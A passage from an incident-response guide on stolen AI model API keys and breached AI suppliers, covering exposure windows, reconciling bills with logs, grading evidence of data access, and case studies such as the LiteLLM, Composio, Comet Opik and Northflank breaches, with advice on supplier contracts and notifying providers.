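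Microsoft has the better argument for most stolen model keys. If the team already knows of several compromised credentials, a short delay to block them all at once is reasonable, provided the data is safe in the meantime. Half an hour should usually be enough. A longer watch makes sense only for a credential that can't reach sensitive data and has a low, hard spending limit, such as the test key capped at $20 a month. Even then, somebody with authority to cut off access should be watching live, with a fixed time for doing so. Decoy keys are a safer way to study an intruder because they expose nothing of value.

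### Conditions for restoring service

The company should revoke the old credential and finish searching for any access the intruder added before it restores the service. A replacement key with the same permissions would leave the company just as exposed if it were stolen. Smith recommends a narrower scope and an explicit spending limit. This would mean giving each of the six applications its own key, restricted to the models and data that application needs, with a daily spending limit based on its normal use.

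Where possible, the replacements should be short-lived. AWS lets a company deny Bedrock requests made with long-term API keys while accepting those made with short-term ones. A company could keep this rule after the incident to block any forgotten long-term keys. Like other denial rules for Bedrock keys, it has to cover both network addresses.

Before real traffic returns, the team should send a test prompt to each endpoint and check that it appears in the logs with the right identity and address. This matters most if the intruder had permission to change logging, because logging may still be off in one Region or going to the wrong place. The team should also check that any spending limits and alerts the intruder removed are working again.

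CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with approval at the important stages and closer monitoring throughout. Bringing back one application at a time makes a new alert easier to trace. An application that uses a Google service account may have to stay offline longer than the rest, because re-enabling the account too soon would make the intruder's tokens valid again.

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a fix but doesn't say how long. For stolen credentials, 30 days is a reasonable minimum, though no study has tested that figure. The thief in the Wiz case waited four days between the first test and the survey of models, and the intruder in the Elastic case was active over 16 days, so a week could easily be too short. During the watch, the team can lower its alert thresholds and investigate every new key or network and any further attempt to use the old credential.

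## Establishing what the intruder reached

Once the team has blocked the intruder, it has to work out what the intruder could have reached and for how long. Suppose a company's applications share a key that lets them send requests to a model through a gateway and search an index of 80,000 documents. Somebody steals the key and uses it for both.

### Setting the exposure window

The exposure window starts at the earliest moment an unauthorised person could have had the credential. It ends when the team has verified that the credential and any sessions opened with it no longer work. In this invented case, the window closed at 15:05 on 17 March. Its length depends heavily on which event the team takes as the start.

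| Event | Time | Window if it began here |
|---|---|---|
| The company creates the key | 12 January | About 64 days |
| A developer copies the key into a code repository that contractors can read | 3 March, 09:10 | 14 days and 6 hours |
| The first request arrives from an unknown address | 12 March, 22:40 | 4 days and 16 hours |
| The first alert fires | 17 March, 13:52 | 73 minutes |

The window should start on 3 March, because any contractor could have taken the key from then on. The team can rule out an earlier leak only because the company's secret store logged every retrieval of the key, and only the company's applications had fetched it. Without that log, the window would have to start when the company created the key.

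Credentials can leak years before they are misused. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into a company in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022, during a security incident at a password management provider. Few companies keep three years of logs, so most of a period that long would be impossible to check.

Published dates for a supplier's breach can also be too narrow. In March 2026, two releases of LiteLLM's gateway software containing credential-stealing code were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before those 40 minutes began, because the thieves had been collecting data for days. A company that checked only for downloads during the 40 minutes could have wrongly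 concluded that it was safe.

When the window of possible access ends depends on the type of credential. Packagist's *Composer 2.9.8 and 2.2.28 fix GitHub Actions token disclosure in error messages* describes a fault that printed access tokens in the logs of automated build jobs. GitHub's standard tokens for these jobs expire when the job ends, but tokens issued to GitHub apps can remain valid afterwards, so the fault exposed some users for longer.

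Some exposure ends only when the customer acts. In May 2026, intruders broke into Composio, which connects AI agents to outside applications. The agent service Hyperagent used Composio, and its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) explains to customers that Composio had revoked access tokens where it could. Neither company could cancel the API keys that customers had entered by hand. Disconnecting an account in Hyperagent's settings removed Hyperagent's copy of the key, but the key kept working until the customer revoked it with the service that issued it.

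### Widening the search

The team starts with everything the stolen credential could open. It then looks for every secret stored there, such as a password or another key, and lists the systems those secrets open. It repeats this for each new system until it finds no more working secrets.

In the invented case, the key gives access to the model, the index and the assistant's saved conversations. The team finds the password for a test database in a setup guide, and an API key for a translation service in a chat where an employee had pasted it. Neither the database nor the translation service holds more secrets, so the search ends there. Each secret has its own exposure window. The setup guide was already in the index on 3 March, so the password's window starts then and stays open until somebody changes the password, which may be days after the team blocked the first key.

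Google Cloud describes a 2025 intrusion in which an intruder used a developer's stolen GitHub token to gain full control of a company's AWS environment in less than 72 hours. The token gave access to the company's code repositories, where the intruder extracted a service account's credentials. The intruder used that account to obtain temporary AWS credentials and create an administrator role, then copied stored files, shut down production servers and made the company's internal code public. An investigation limited to what the original token could access would have covered GitHub and missed AWS. The malware that stole the token had also posted it in a public repository, and Google attributes the token's first use to a different group, so investigators had more than one intruder to trace.

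An intrusion can also start with a mailbox. Kapoor (2026) reports in *The Composio Breach* that the intruders at Composio began with an access token for one employee's Gmail account and ended up with about 5,241 API keys and 5,001 GitHub tokens.

Ending an investigation too early can leave victims unaware for weeks, and closing the compromised environment doesn't cancel stolen tokens that give access to accounts elsewhere. The AI company Context.ai reports in its notice *Security Update* that it stopped an intrusion into its AWS environment, hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and closed the environment. A month later, with information from the hosting company Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken access tokens for some of its consumer users, and had apparently used one.

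The team should search its logs for secrets too. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that a fault in its gateway could copy API keys in plain text into spending logs and traces, where anyone with access could read them. LiteLLM gave the duration of the fault as unknown, so there is no firm date for when those keys were first exposed. To find the source of a leak, Smith recommends searching old versions of code, build logs, ticket attachments and the settings of AI agents. The team should search these places for further secrets as well.

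Having a second team assess the intrusion is useful at this stage. After an intruder stole its key in March, METR (2026) searched for further compromise by hand and with AI agents, while its security consultant, Calif, carried out a separate assessment. METR also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, although the intruder had broken into a different machine. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic work, and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment.

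### Reconciling the bill with the logs

The provider's usage totals are a good check on the company's own logs, because an intruder who can delete those logs usually can't change the provider's records. In the invented case, the team compares the totals with the logs for the whole exposure window.

| Item | Text tokens |
|---|---|
| Use billed to the key | 900 million |
| Use recorded by the company's applications | 610 million |
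| Requests identified as the intruder's in the gateway log | 240 million |
| Unexplained | 50 million |

Some of the unexplained use may be innocent. The applications may not count requests that the gateway retried, or instructions that the gateway added to each prompt. A developer may have run tests with the key outside the applications. The provider and the company may also use different time zones for their daily totals, which would put some use at either end of the window in the wrong period.

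The provider's daily totals can help distinguish these explanations from misuse. If the 50 million text tokens are spread evenly, at about 3.5 million a day, a forgotten program or a counting error is likely. If nearly all of them fall on 8 and 9 March, misuse by the intruder is more likely. A full disk stopped the gateway log and the record of retrieved documents on those two days, so any requests the intruder made then would be missing from the 240 million.

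The team should compare text tokens rather than spending, because the price of the same usage can change. In July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM's gateway disrupted prompt caching, which gives a discount on text that the provider has recently processed. Some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled, although their usage had not changed and their requests still succeeded, so a team that compared only spending might have suspected theft.

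Even a bill that matches the logs exactly would not show that the documents were safe. Suppose each search adds passages from eight documents to the prompt and uses about 4,000 text tokens, including the answer. The intruder could have retrieved passages from 1,240 documents in 155 searches, using about 620,000 text tokens. That is less than 0.3% of the use already attributed to the intruder, so an ordinary counting error could hide a large theft of documents.

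The unexplained 50 million tokens would be enough for 12,500 searches, which could return a passage from every document in the index. An intruder who used the key to search the index directly, without querying the model, would have used no text tokens. The comparison also misses anyone who used the assistant through a stolen employee login, because the application would have counted those requests as its own.

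### Grading the evidence

The team can give each document, database or account one of three grades.

| Grade | Evidence required | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Access confirmed | A record linking the intruder to a successful read, or a copy found in the intruder's possession | Permission to read the item |
| Access possible | The credential could have opened the item during the window, and the records don't settle whether it did | A theoretical route that the permissions blocked throughout the window |
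| Access ruled out | Proof that the intruder had no route to the item, or complete read logs for the whole window with no unexplained access | A missing log, a lack of alerts or a lack of ransom demands |

In the invented case, the retrieval records link 1,240 of the 80,000 documents in the index to the intruder's requests, so access to those is confirmed. The logs rule out access to the other 78,760 on every day except 8 and 9 March, when the intruder could have read any document in the index. The overall grade for the 78,760 is therefore "possible".

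This result depends on when the window starts, because the days with missing logs come before the first known request on 12 March. A team that started its window at that request would have found complete logs and wrongly ruled out access to 78,760 documents.

Missing logs never support the third grade, because the gap would look the same whether the intruder had read every document or none. Even a very short gap can matter. An intruder who retrieved eight documents a search would need at least 10,000 searches to cover the whole index. Those 10,000 searches would take six seconds at the speed of the CrowdStrike case that Shivam reports, and less than three hours at one search a second.

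The team should also find out why the logs are missing. Google Cloud reports that nearly all major ransomware gangs, along with sophisticated state-sponsored groups, delete logs or other evidence. A full disk would be an innocent explanation, but a deletion command from a stolen account would suggest that the intruder deleted the logs to hide something. Logs that seem complete need checking too, because months of events can go missing unnoticed, as they did at OpenAI (2026).

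A lack of ransom demands is also weak evidence that no data was stolen. Among the cloud intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025, 45% involved data theft with no extortion attempt by the time of the investigation, while 28% involved data theft with signs of extortion.

The team can sometimes rule out access without any read logs. If the stolen key never had permission to open the payroll database, and none of the secrets found in the wider search opened it either, the intruder could not have reached the payroll data. The team needs the permission history to establish this, because today's settings may differ from those on 8 March.

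Other records can show the most an intruder could have taken, though they don't change any document's grade. CoSAI recommends checking the logs of connected components, such as web servers and databases. Suppose the company's firewall logs show that only 18 megabytes went to unknown addresses on the two missing days. If a 300-word passage is about 1,800 bytes, 18 megabytes could hold 10,000 uncompressed passages. The intruder probably didn't copy text from all 80,000 documents, but the team still can't tell which ones the intruder left alone.

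A "possible" finding can include an estimate of how likely the access was. METR's exposed transcripts would belong in this grade, with a note that METR considers it highly unlikely anyone read them. For credentials, it is usually best to assume the intruder obtained them, because replacing them takes little effort compared with the risk of leaving them exposed. Composio could neither confirm nor rule out that the intruders had taken more than the GitHub tokens first identified, so Hyperagent advised customers to treat every token connected through Composio as potentially exposed.

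Cisco's incident response team says organisations with comprehensive logs can complete an investigation in days, while those without them may never finish.

### Places that ordinary investigations miss

An investigator used to databases and file servers may overlook the copies of data that an AI application creates.

| Place | What to check | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | Reads and exports from the chat database, the gateway log and the provider's storage | Investigators use them as evidence and forget that they also contain confidential data |
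| Conversation memory | Facts the intruder could read, and instructions they may have added | The application may store it separately from the chats |
| Uploaded and training files | Listings, downloads and replaced files | Files can remain long after the training has finished |
| Search index | Added, changed or deleted entries, and altered permissions | The original documents may be untouched |
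| Models and settings | New model versions, changed instructions and disabled filters | The model may keep the same name |
| Copies of answers | Emails, tickets and reports that repeat confidential text | The copies don't have the original document's access restrictions |

Saved answers, like logged prompts, can expose the contents of documents that the stolen credential could not open. For example, an authorised employee may have asked the assistant to summarise a salary report. Investigators can find such material by searching for distinctive names, figures or phrases from the most sensitive documents.

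The team can't reliably recover a missing answer by resending the intruder's prompt because, as CoSAI points out, a model generally won't produce exactly the same output from the same input. If the answers are gone but the retrieval records survive, the safest assumption is that the intruder saw everything the assistant retrieved.

To find changes to an index or a model, the team needs to compare it with a copy from before the exposure window. In the invented case, a backup from 10 March might already contain the intruder's changes, so the team should use one from before 3 March. Cisco also recommends saving the model, its settings and its active filters as they were during the incident, before anyone repairs them.

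Stolen access can also affect future models because, as CoSAI notes, user inputs may become training data. If the company trains its models on past conversations, the intruder's 240 million text tokens could make up more than a quarter of the material from those two weeks. The team should remove the intruder's conversations before the next training run.

If a company has already fine-tuned a model on confidential files, it is harder to establish what the intruder reached, because the model may repeat parts of those files in its answers. Cisco explains that nobody can ask a model for a complete list of what it has memorised. Investigators can, however, use a method called membership inference to estimate whether particular records, such as those of a well-known customer, were in the training data. A positive result helps to identify people at risk but doesn't show that the intruder extracted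 their data, and extraction is still possible after a negative result because the test is only an estimate.

### Whether the intruder was copying the model

The intruder may have wanted the model's answers for distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which the senders of more than 100,000 prompts tried to extract Gemini's full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. The senders told Gemini to reason in the user's language. Google inferred from the wide range of questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

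The number of requests alone would not have revealed this purpose. A reseller handling ten million calls a day, the low end of Unit 42's figure for resale services, would pass 100,000 calls in less than 15 minutes. An alert based only on volume would therefore catch many resellers but could miss a campaign to copy a model.

In the invented case, the intruder's 240 million text tokens would be enough for 240,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, more than twice the number of prompts in the Gemini campaign. Copying is possible, but resale would explain the volume just as well. To tell them apart, the team would need the text of the prompts. Repeated requests for the model's full reasoning would suggest copying.

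A low volume is more informative, because a few hundred exchanges are too few to copy a wide range of abilities. They might still help somebody imitate a narrow one, such as sorting customer emails, and the intruder may be spreading a larger campaign over several companies' keys.

Google Threat Intelligence Group considers this kind of copying a greater risk for model developers and service providers than for ordinary users. A company that rents a public model loses money and perhaps documents in an intrusion, while one that has trained its own model for financial analysis could also lose an advantage over its competitors.

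### Why endpoint access is different from access to the weights

Running a copy of a model requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model endpoint doesn't normally return them, so the key in the invented case gave the intruder no direct way to copy the provider's model.

Theft of the weights is more serious than access to an endpoint because the owner can't revoke a stolen copy. An intruder using an endpoint faces rate limits, filters and logging, and loses access when the credential stops working. Somebody with a copy of the weights can run the model privately for as long as they like and may be able to remove its safeguards. Cisco adds that they can make unlimited attempts to extract memorised training data, and the owner would have no record of those attempts.

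A company that hosts its own model should check separately whether anyone reached the weights. These are usually stored as ordinary files, so evidence of access would be in storage and network logs, as reads of the model files, copies of the server's disk or large outbound transfers. A fairly small model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, while the intruder's 240 million text tokens amount to only about one gigabyte, at roughly four bytes each.

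File size is a less reliable clue for a fine-tuned model. The company may store its changes in a separate adapter file of perhaps 100 megabytes, which an intruder could combine with a public copy of the original model. A search limited to large transfers could miss that theft, so the team also needs to check who read the adapter file.

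## When a gateway or outside supplier is breached

When an intruder breaks into a supplier's systems, the supplier holds most of the evidence, so the company can't rely on its own logs alone to investigate, as it could if its own systems were breached. It may first learn of the theft from the supplier's notice or from its own bill for model usage.

### Why intruders go after suppliers

Other suppliers besides gateways also need their customers' secrets. An evaluation platform often uses one model to grade another's answers, and it needs keys to call the grading model. A hosting service stores the environment variables of every program it runs. An attacker who breaks into one of these suppliers can therefore get keys from many companies at once.

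In May 2026, intruders got into an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, an evaluation platform. According to SecurityWeek, the account probably gave them access to the keys customers use for AI models. The breach affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their model use. In October, The Hacker News reported that a breach at OpenCode, a coding tool, might have exposed the provider keys of 1.4% of its users (*OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026).

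Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) gives the timeline of a breach at Northflank, a hosting service, on 30 October. Northflank received a security alert at 11:43 UTC, its engineers looked at it a minute later, and they made a first network fix at 12:02. Customers still reported that strangers had used their AI keys. Northflank told customers to assume that the intruders had decrypted every environment variable. A hosting service has to decrypt a variable before passing it to the customer's program, so encryption offers little protection against someone who controls the running service.

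As with any stolen key, the customer's model logs contain no sign of the theft until somebody uses the key. Even the first use can be hard to spot, because the supplier's servers already send requests with that key from outside the customer's network.

### LiteLLM's October 2026 breach

Many companies run LiteLLM's gateway software on their own machines. In October 2026, an intruder used LiteLLM's release system to send those companies a version that stole credentials. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work at LiteLLM, trace the attack to a mistake made in May.

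1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but it never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, an intruder used the master key to enter the platform and took a GitHub access token from it. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second login step when the intruder used it for sensitive changes.
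3. The intruder then added code to internal repositories so that automated build jobs would copy out their secrets. This produced access tokens belonging to two engineers. The intruder also searched LiteLLM's other systems, mainly for keys to AI models.
4. The next target was the repository that controls releases. The intruder proposed a change that would make it fetch code from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved. The intruder then used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.
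5. On 21 October, the intruder started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally has to come from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish fixes faster.
6. The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. The version was unavailable on PyPI by 13:23, but the Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software) stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

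The master key still worked 136 days after LiteLLM published it. Overwriting the file did not secure the key, because anyone who had seen the earlier version could have copied it, and GitHub can keep overwritten versions available. Revoking the key in May would have prevented anyone from using it to gain access after that.

LiteLLM also had 11 days to notice the intruder. An alert for any change to the release repository's protection could have fired before the malicious version appeared. A decoy key among the build secrets might have given several days' warning, since the intruder was collecting keys from there.

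Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, reports that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser passwords and the provider keys stored in the gateway's database. A second component repeated the theft every hour and could download further code.

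Customers who checked the release's digital signature would have found nothing wrong. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) ("LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a credential stealer") explains that LiteLLM's real release system had built and signed the release. Comparing it with the public source code would have revealed more. Singh found that the source published with the release contained an extra line that pulled in the malicious files, and that the code LiteLLM had labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub had the version number 1.108.0 in it.

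The release was on PyPI for nearly two hours. Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of affected companies is probably much smaller, because automated build systems can download the same package many times. Martin reports that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release by 26 October. That is weak evidence that little harm occurred, because five days is a short time to investigate and few victims of key theft go public.

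The attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials at roughly 16:10 UTC to see which of Amazon's AI models they could use. This was about four and a half hours after the release appeared and less than three hours after it disappeared from PyPI. An engineer who started replacing keys when the release disappeared, at 20 minutes each, would have finished eight before the tests began.

### How the March compromise differed

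Attackers had already published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, by a different method.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker published them | Uploaded them directly to PyPI, probably with stolen credentials | Used LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March | About an hour and three quarters from 11:40 UTC on 21 October |
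| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious until 14:20 UTC |
| Suspected attacker | TeamPCP, a hacking group | Unidentified |
| Reported scale | More than 2,500 organisations possibly exposed | About 49,000 downloads |

LiteLLM's March notice, *Security Update*, links the theft to an earlier breach of Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used when building its software. Trend Micro says TeamPCP's campaign reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used and did not specifically target AI systems. The October intruder, by contrast, was looking mainly for keys to AI models. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP.

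After March, LiteLLM built a new release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its Docker images. These measures make it harder to publish a release from outside the system, but in October the intruder used the system itself. LiteLLM has since stopped signing releases with a stored key. This leaves one less secret to steal, but it would probably not have stopped the October attack, because the real system did the signing.

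Customers did not learn the scale of the March theft until 11 August, when the security company CloudSEK published its count, 140 days after the malicious versions appeared (paddo, 2026, *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*). CloudSEK compiled the count from stolen data that the attackers had left in public. A company that waited to see its name on a list before replacing its keys would have left them usable for nearly five months.

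### Gateways left open, and when to install updates

Attackers can take over some gateways without breaching a supplier. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes Wiz's scan of 3,074 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login, so anyone who found one could act as its administrator. LiteLLM let administrators run their own code on the server, so a stranger could take over the machine as well as spend the owner's money.

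Wiz also found that the part of the gateway that connects models to outside tools accepted any made-up access token as a valid login. Wiz confirmed the fault on hundreds of public installations. Attackers used it against Wiz's decoys, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of faults that attackers are known to have exploited.

LiteLLM has fixed both the login fault and the code-running fault, but an update does not replace a default key that the owner never changed. The 9.6% applies only to installations that Wiz could reach from the internet. Many companies keep their gateways on internal networks, so the share of all LiteLLM users with this problem is probably lower.

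The scan also complicates the usual advice about updates. KIberblick recommends pinning the version a company uses and waiting a few days before installing a new one. That would have avoided both malicious releases, since each was available for no more than a few hours. But delaying the login fix in the same way would have left a company's gateway open to an attack already in use.

A sensible compromise is to delay routine releases and install urgent security fixes quickly, but first on a machine that holds only decoy keys. Credential-stealing malware would copy the decoys, and any attempt to use them would raise an alarm. In October, this might have raised an alarm the same afternoon. It would fail if the attacker tried other victims' keys first, so it is a useful extra check but doesn't prove that a release is safe.

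### Comet Opik and a warning from an AI provider

Comet makes Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, recounts Comet's disclosure of an intrusion between 24 and 26 October. The intruder used an API key from an inactive user account to enter a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights and no access to customers' workspaces.

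A flaw in Opik's settings then let the intruder take 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet has not explained exactly how this worked, but it now makes users re-enter a saved key whenever they change the provider's address. Opik hides a saved key on screen but continues to use it. Brinsa infers from the fix that somebody could change the address while keeping the saved key, and Opik would then have sent the key to the new address.

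Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet has since added monitoring for changes to provider settings and for unusual outgoing traffic. A change of provider address is particularly suitable for an alert because it is rare and leaves a clear record if the platform logs it.

Comet says the intruder did not reach customers' data, accounts or provider keys. It bases this on access logs, including those for every account the intruder created. The logs are good evidence if they are complete.

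The breach was on Comet's own service, but earlier versions of the open-source software had the same flaw. Brinsa points out that a standard self-hosted installation also has no login, so anyone who can reach it can change the provider settings. Upgrading adds the rule about entering the key again, but a standard installation still does not restrict where Opik can send requests unless the owner turns that protection on.

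### What a customer should do

The customer should first find out which secrets the supplier held, ideally from a current list. Without one, the team can check the supplier's settings pages, the company's secret store and the key lists at each AI provider. It should look beyond AI keys, because a hosting service may also hold database passwords and payment keys. For a gateway on the company's own machine, KIberblick's list, based on LiteLLM's advice, includes the provider keys, the gateway's master and virtual keys, the database password, the machine's cloud credentials, SSH keys and the logins of any other tools on that machine.

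The supplier may depend on another company that the customer has never heard of. After the hosting company Vercel reported a breach in April 2026, AI Stats, a gateway service, replaced its own internal secrets. According to its *Security Notice* (2026), it did not replace the keys its customers managed and advised them to do so. Other breaches do not require customers to replace their keys. When intruders broke into the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025, OpenAI told its API customers that the incident involved limited analytics data and no API keys.

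The team should replace the secrets before the supplier finishes investigating. Braintrust advised every customer to do this during its own investigation, according to Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. Early findings may also be wrong. The day after the LiteLLM release, KIberblick reported that the company suspected the GitHub tokens had come from the logs of an exposed gateway. A day later, Jensen and Wang instead blamed the master key from May.

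As in the Composio breach, the customer has to revoke each old key with the company that issued it. The customer also has to end any sessions opened with those keys. The customer should not give the supplier a new key until the supplier has confirmed that the intruder is out, because the intruder could steal that one too. Northflank was still making network fixes at 13:05, 82 minutes after its first alert, so a customer who had entered new keys at noon might have had to replace them again. If the customer cannot do without the service, it can provide a temporary key with a small daily spending limit and no access to stored data.

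Next, the team searches for any use of the old secrets since the earliest date they could have been stolen. That date depends on what the supplier held. For a company that ran the malicious LiteLLM version, it is 21 October, when the company installed that version. A company that had given LiteLLM one of its own keys should search from 10 October, when the intruder is known to have entered. Searching from 27 May would be safer, because anyone could have found the master key from then on.

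As in the Drift case, the clearest sign of theft is a request from an address that does not belong to the supplier. An intruder on the supplier's servers would use the supplier's normal addresses, so the customer should also ask the supplier how many requests it made with each key and compare that figure with the provider's total. Signs of the LiteLLM malware include connections to a lookalike domain and Python programs that request the machine's cloud credentials. On AWS, the team should look for GetCallerIdentity calls by the machine's role around the time of installation, and for later use of that role's credentials from elsewhere.

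The team should check the affected machine by searching for the malicious files by name, because the usual command for finding the installed version starts Python, which would run the malware again. Restarting a container can erase traces of the malware, so the team should replace the keys even if the search finds nothing.

Customers also need specific answers from the supplier. A supplier can easily answer "Was our data affected?" with a general reassurance, but the following questions are harder to answer vaguely.

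| Question | A useful answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which of our secrets could the intruder read in usable form? | A list by name, with the time each one was last used | Encrypted storage may not have protected them |
| When could the intruder first have had access? | A date and the record that supports it | The customer's log search starts there |
| Which logs did you check, and do they have gaps? | Named logs, the period they cover and any missing days | "No evidence" means little if nobody kept the logs |
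| Which addresses and programs did the intruder use? | A list the customer can search for | It may reveal use that looked normal |
| Which secrets have you revoked, and which must we revoke? | Two separate lists | Each side may assume the other has done it |
| Is it safe to enter new keys? | A time, and what the supplier checked | The intruder might steal the replacements |
| Did one of your own suppliers cause this? | The supplier's name and its notice | The same breach may affect the customer's other services |

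The team should ask for a first answer the same day, even if it is incomplete, and record when each answer changes.

### What to settle by contract

A contract can oblige a supplier to answer these questions, but only if the customer negotiates the terms before a breach. The most urgent question is how soon the supplier must give warning. The LiteLLM attacker took about four and a half hours to begin testing stolen credentials, so a limit of 72 hours, or even 24, would be too late to prevent the first use. The deadline should run from the moment the supplier suspects a breach, because confirmation can take weeks. The warning should go to a contact who is available at night. The customer still needs its own alerts and spending limits for every key it gives to a supplier.

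The customer should also ask the supplier to commit to keeping access logs for a year and providing the relevant entries on request. The supplier should commit to publishing the network addresses from which it uses customers' keys, so that the customer can restrict the keys to those addresses. It should also agree to name the companies that host or process customers' secrets, and to give notice before adding another. When the contract ends, it should delete the secrets and confirm this in writing, but the customer should still revoke them.

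Brinsa suggests testing some of this before signing. The customer can remove a test user from the supplier's platform and see how long that user's API key keeps working. It can also try to change a provider's address using an ordinary user's role, and check whether the platform blocks the change or sends an alert. Comet's breach began with an inactive account, so the customer should ask how the supplier finds such accounts and whether the keys for them expire.

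Each supplier, like each application, should have its own key, so that revoking the key interrupts only that supplier's service. Brinsa adds that the team deciding whether to release a product needs to know when the product's evaluations have stopped. Otherwise, the team may rely on out-of-date results.

The contract should also specify who pays for use of a key stolen from the supplier. AI providers usually bill the key's owner, and the supplier may limit its liability to a few months' fees. If a customer pays $500 a month for an evaluation platform and the supplier's liability is capped at twelve months' fees, the customer could recover at most $6,000. A thief running up charges at $125,000 an hour, the rate of the fastest theft in Google's report, would exceed that in less than three minutes. A low spending limit on the supplier's key is therefore likely to save more money than long negotiations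 over liability.

Free open-source software usually comes without such a contract. Its developers may publish a warning, as LiteLLM did, but they generally have no duty to contact each user and may not know who the users are. A company that depends on such software should follow its security notices and record which machines run each version. LiteLLM says the October release did not affect customers using its private enterprise version, which it distributes separately. Paying for a separate version can reduce exposure to an attack on the public one, but the customer should ask whether the same people and systems control both.

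## Telling providers, customers and authorities

A company that finds a stolen credential should contact the provider of the model or cloud platform the same day, because the provider may not keep its records for long. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. In the invented case of the 80,000 documents, somebody could have taken the key at any time from 3 March. If the company first wrote to OpenAI on 10 April, the logs for 3 to 10 March would probably be gone, including those for the two days missing from the company's own logs.

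### What the provider can see, and what to send it

A provider can compare accounts, which no customer can do. On 3 August 2026, a customer of the data analysis company Metabase reported that somebody had created an API key outside working hours. From the customer's side, an employee working late could have created it. Metabase then noticed that a single network address had created keys on two customers' systems, calling the same endpoints in the same order (Al-Sakran, 2026, *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*). Metabase blocked the first endpoint in the attack for all its hosted customers and found a previously unknown flaw behind it.

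A model provider may also have records of failed requests, full network addresses and details of the caller's software that the customer's logs lack. But it can't always fill these gaps, as with OpenAI's lost audit events.

The first message to the provider should include:

- the account and the ID of the stolen key, but never the key itself
- the exposure window in UTC, and the time when the key stopped working
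- the suspicious addresses, client names and models, with a few request IDs
- a short description of normal use, so that the provider can tell the two apart
- a request to preserve the logs, and to check whether the same source used any of the company's other credentials.

The team should leave prompts and documents out of the support ticket, since including them would create another copy of data the intruder may have read. Reporting the intrusion early helps the team show that any illegal requests came from the intruder. Throughout its response to the March theft, METR updated the AI company that had supplied its credits.

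### Disputing the charges

Victims may not get a refund. Unit 42 warns that the charges can bankrupt a small business. The three developers in Mexico with the $82,314 bill asked Google for relief, and a Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. Maruccia reports that Google had offered no adjustment, and that the developers feared insolvency even if they had to pay only a third of the bill, about $27,400. The developers also filed a complaint with the FBI.

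Google did refund a reader who commented on the same article, returning about $1,000 after the reader accidentally left a program running. The investigation took about a day. This was an accident rather than a theft, and the sum was much smaller, so the case is weak evidence of what a victim of key theft can expect.

The customer probably has the strongest case against charges it could not have prevented. Some Google keys kept working for about 16 minutes after researchers deleted them. In a theft costing $2,083 a minute, those 16 minutes would add about $33,300. The customer should list such charges separately, along with any for use beyond a hard spending limit, and attach the record of when it deleted the key or set the limit.

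The company should also ask the provider in writing to put the disputed charges on hold before the invoice falls due. If it stops the card payment without the provider's agreement, the provider might suspend the account and take the company's product offline. A company with cyber insurance should tell the insurer at once, since many policies require prompt notice.

### When somebody else finds the intrusion

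Warnings of unauthorised access often come from outside the company. An AI provider alerted Comet, and a security researcher found METR's exposed query service. A company therefore needs a contact address that someone checks every day, including weekends. It can publish the address on its website and ideally also in security.txt, a small file that researchers know to check. It should also name a security contact in each provider account. Otherwise, the warning may go to whoever opened the account, who may have left the company or work in finance.

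An attacker could send a fake warning about a stolen key to trick the team into revealing a working one. The person on duty should sign in to the provider's website in the usual way instead of following a link, and should never send a key to prove ownership. If the warning comes from a researcher, the team should ask what the researcher opened and whether they kept copies. A bounty like METR's gives others a reason to report what they find.

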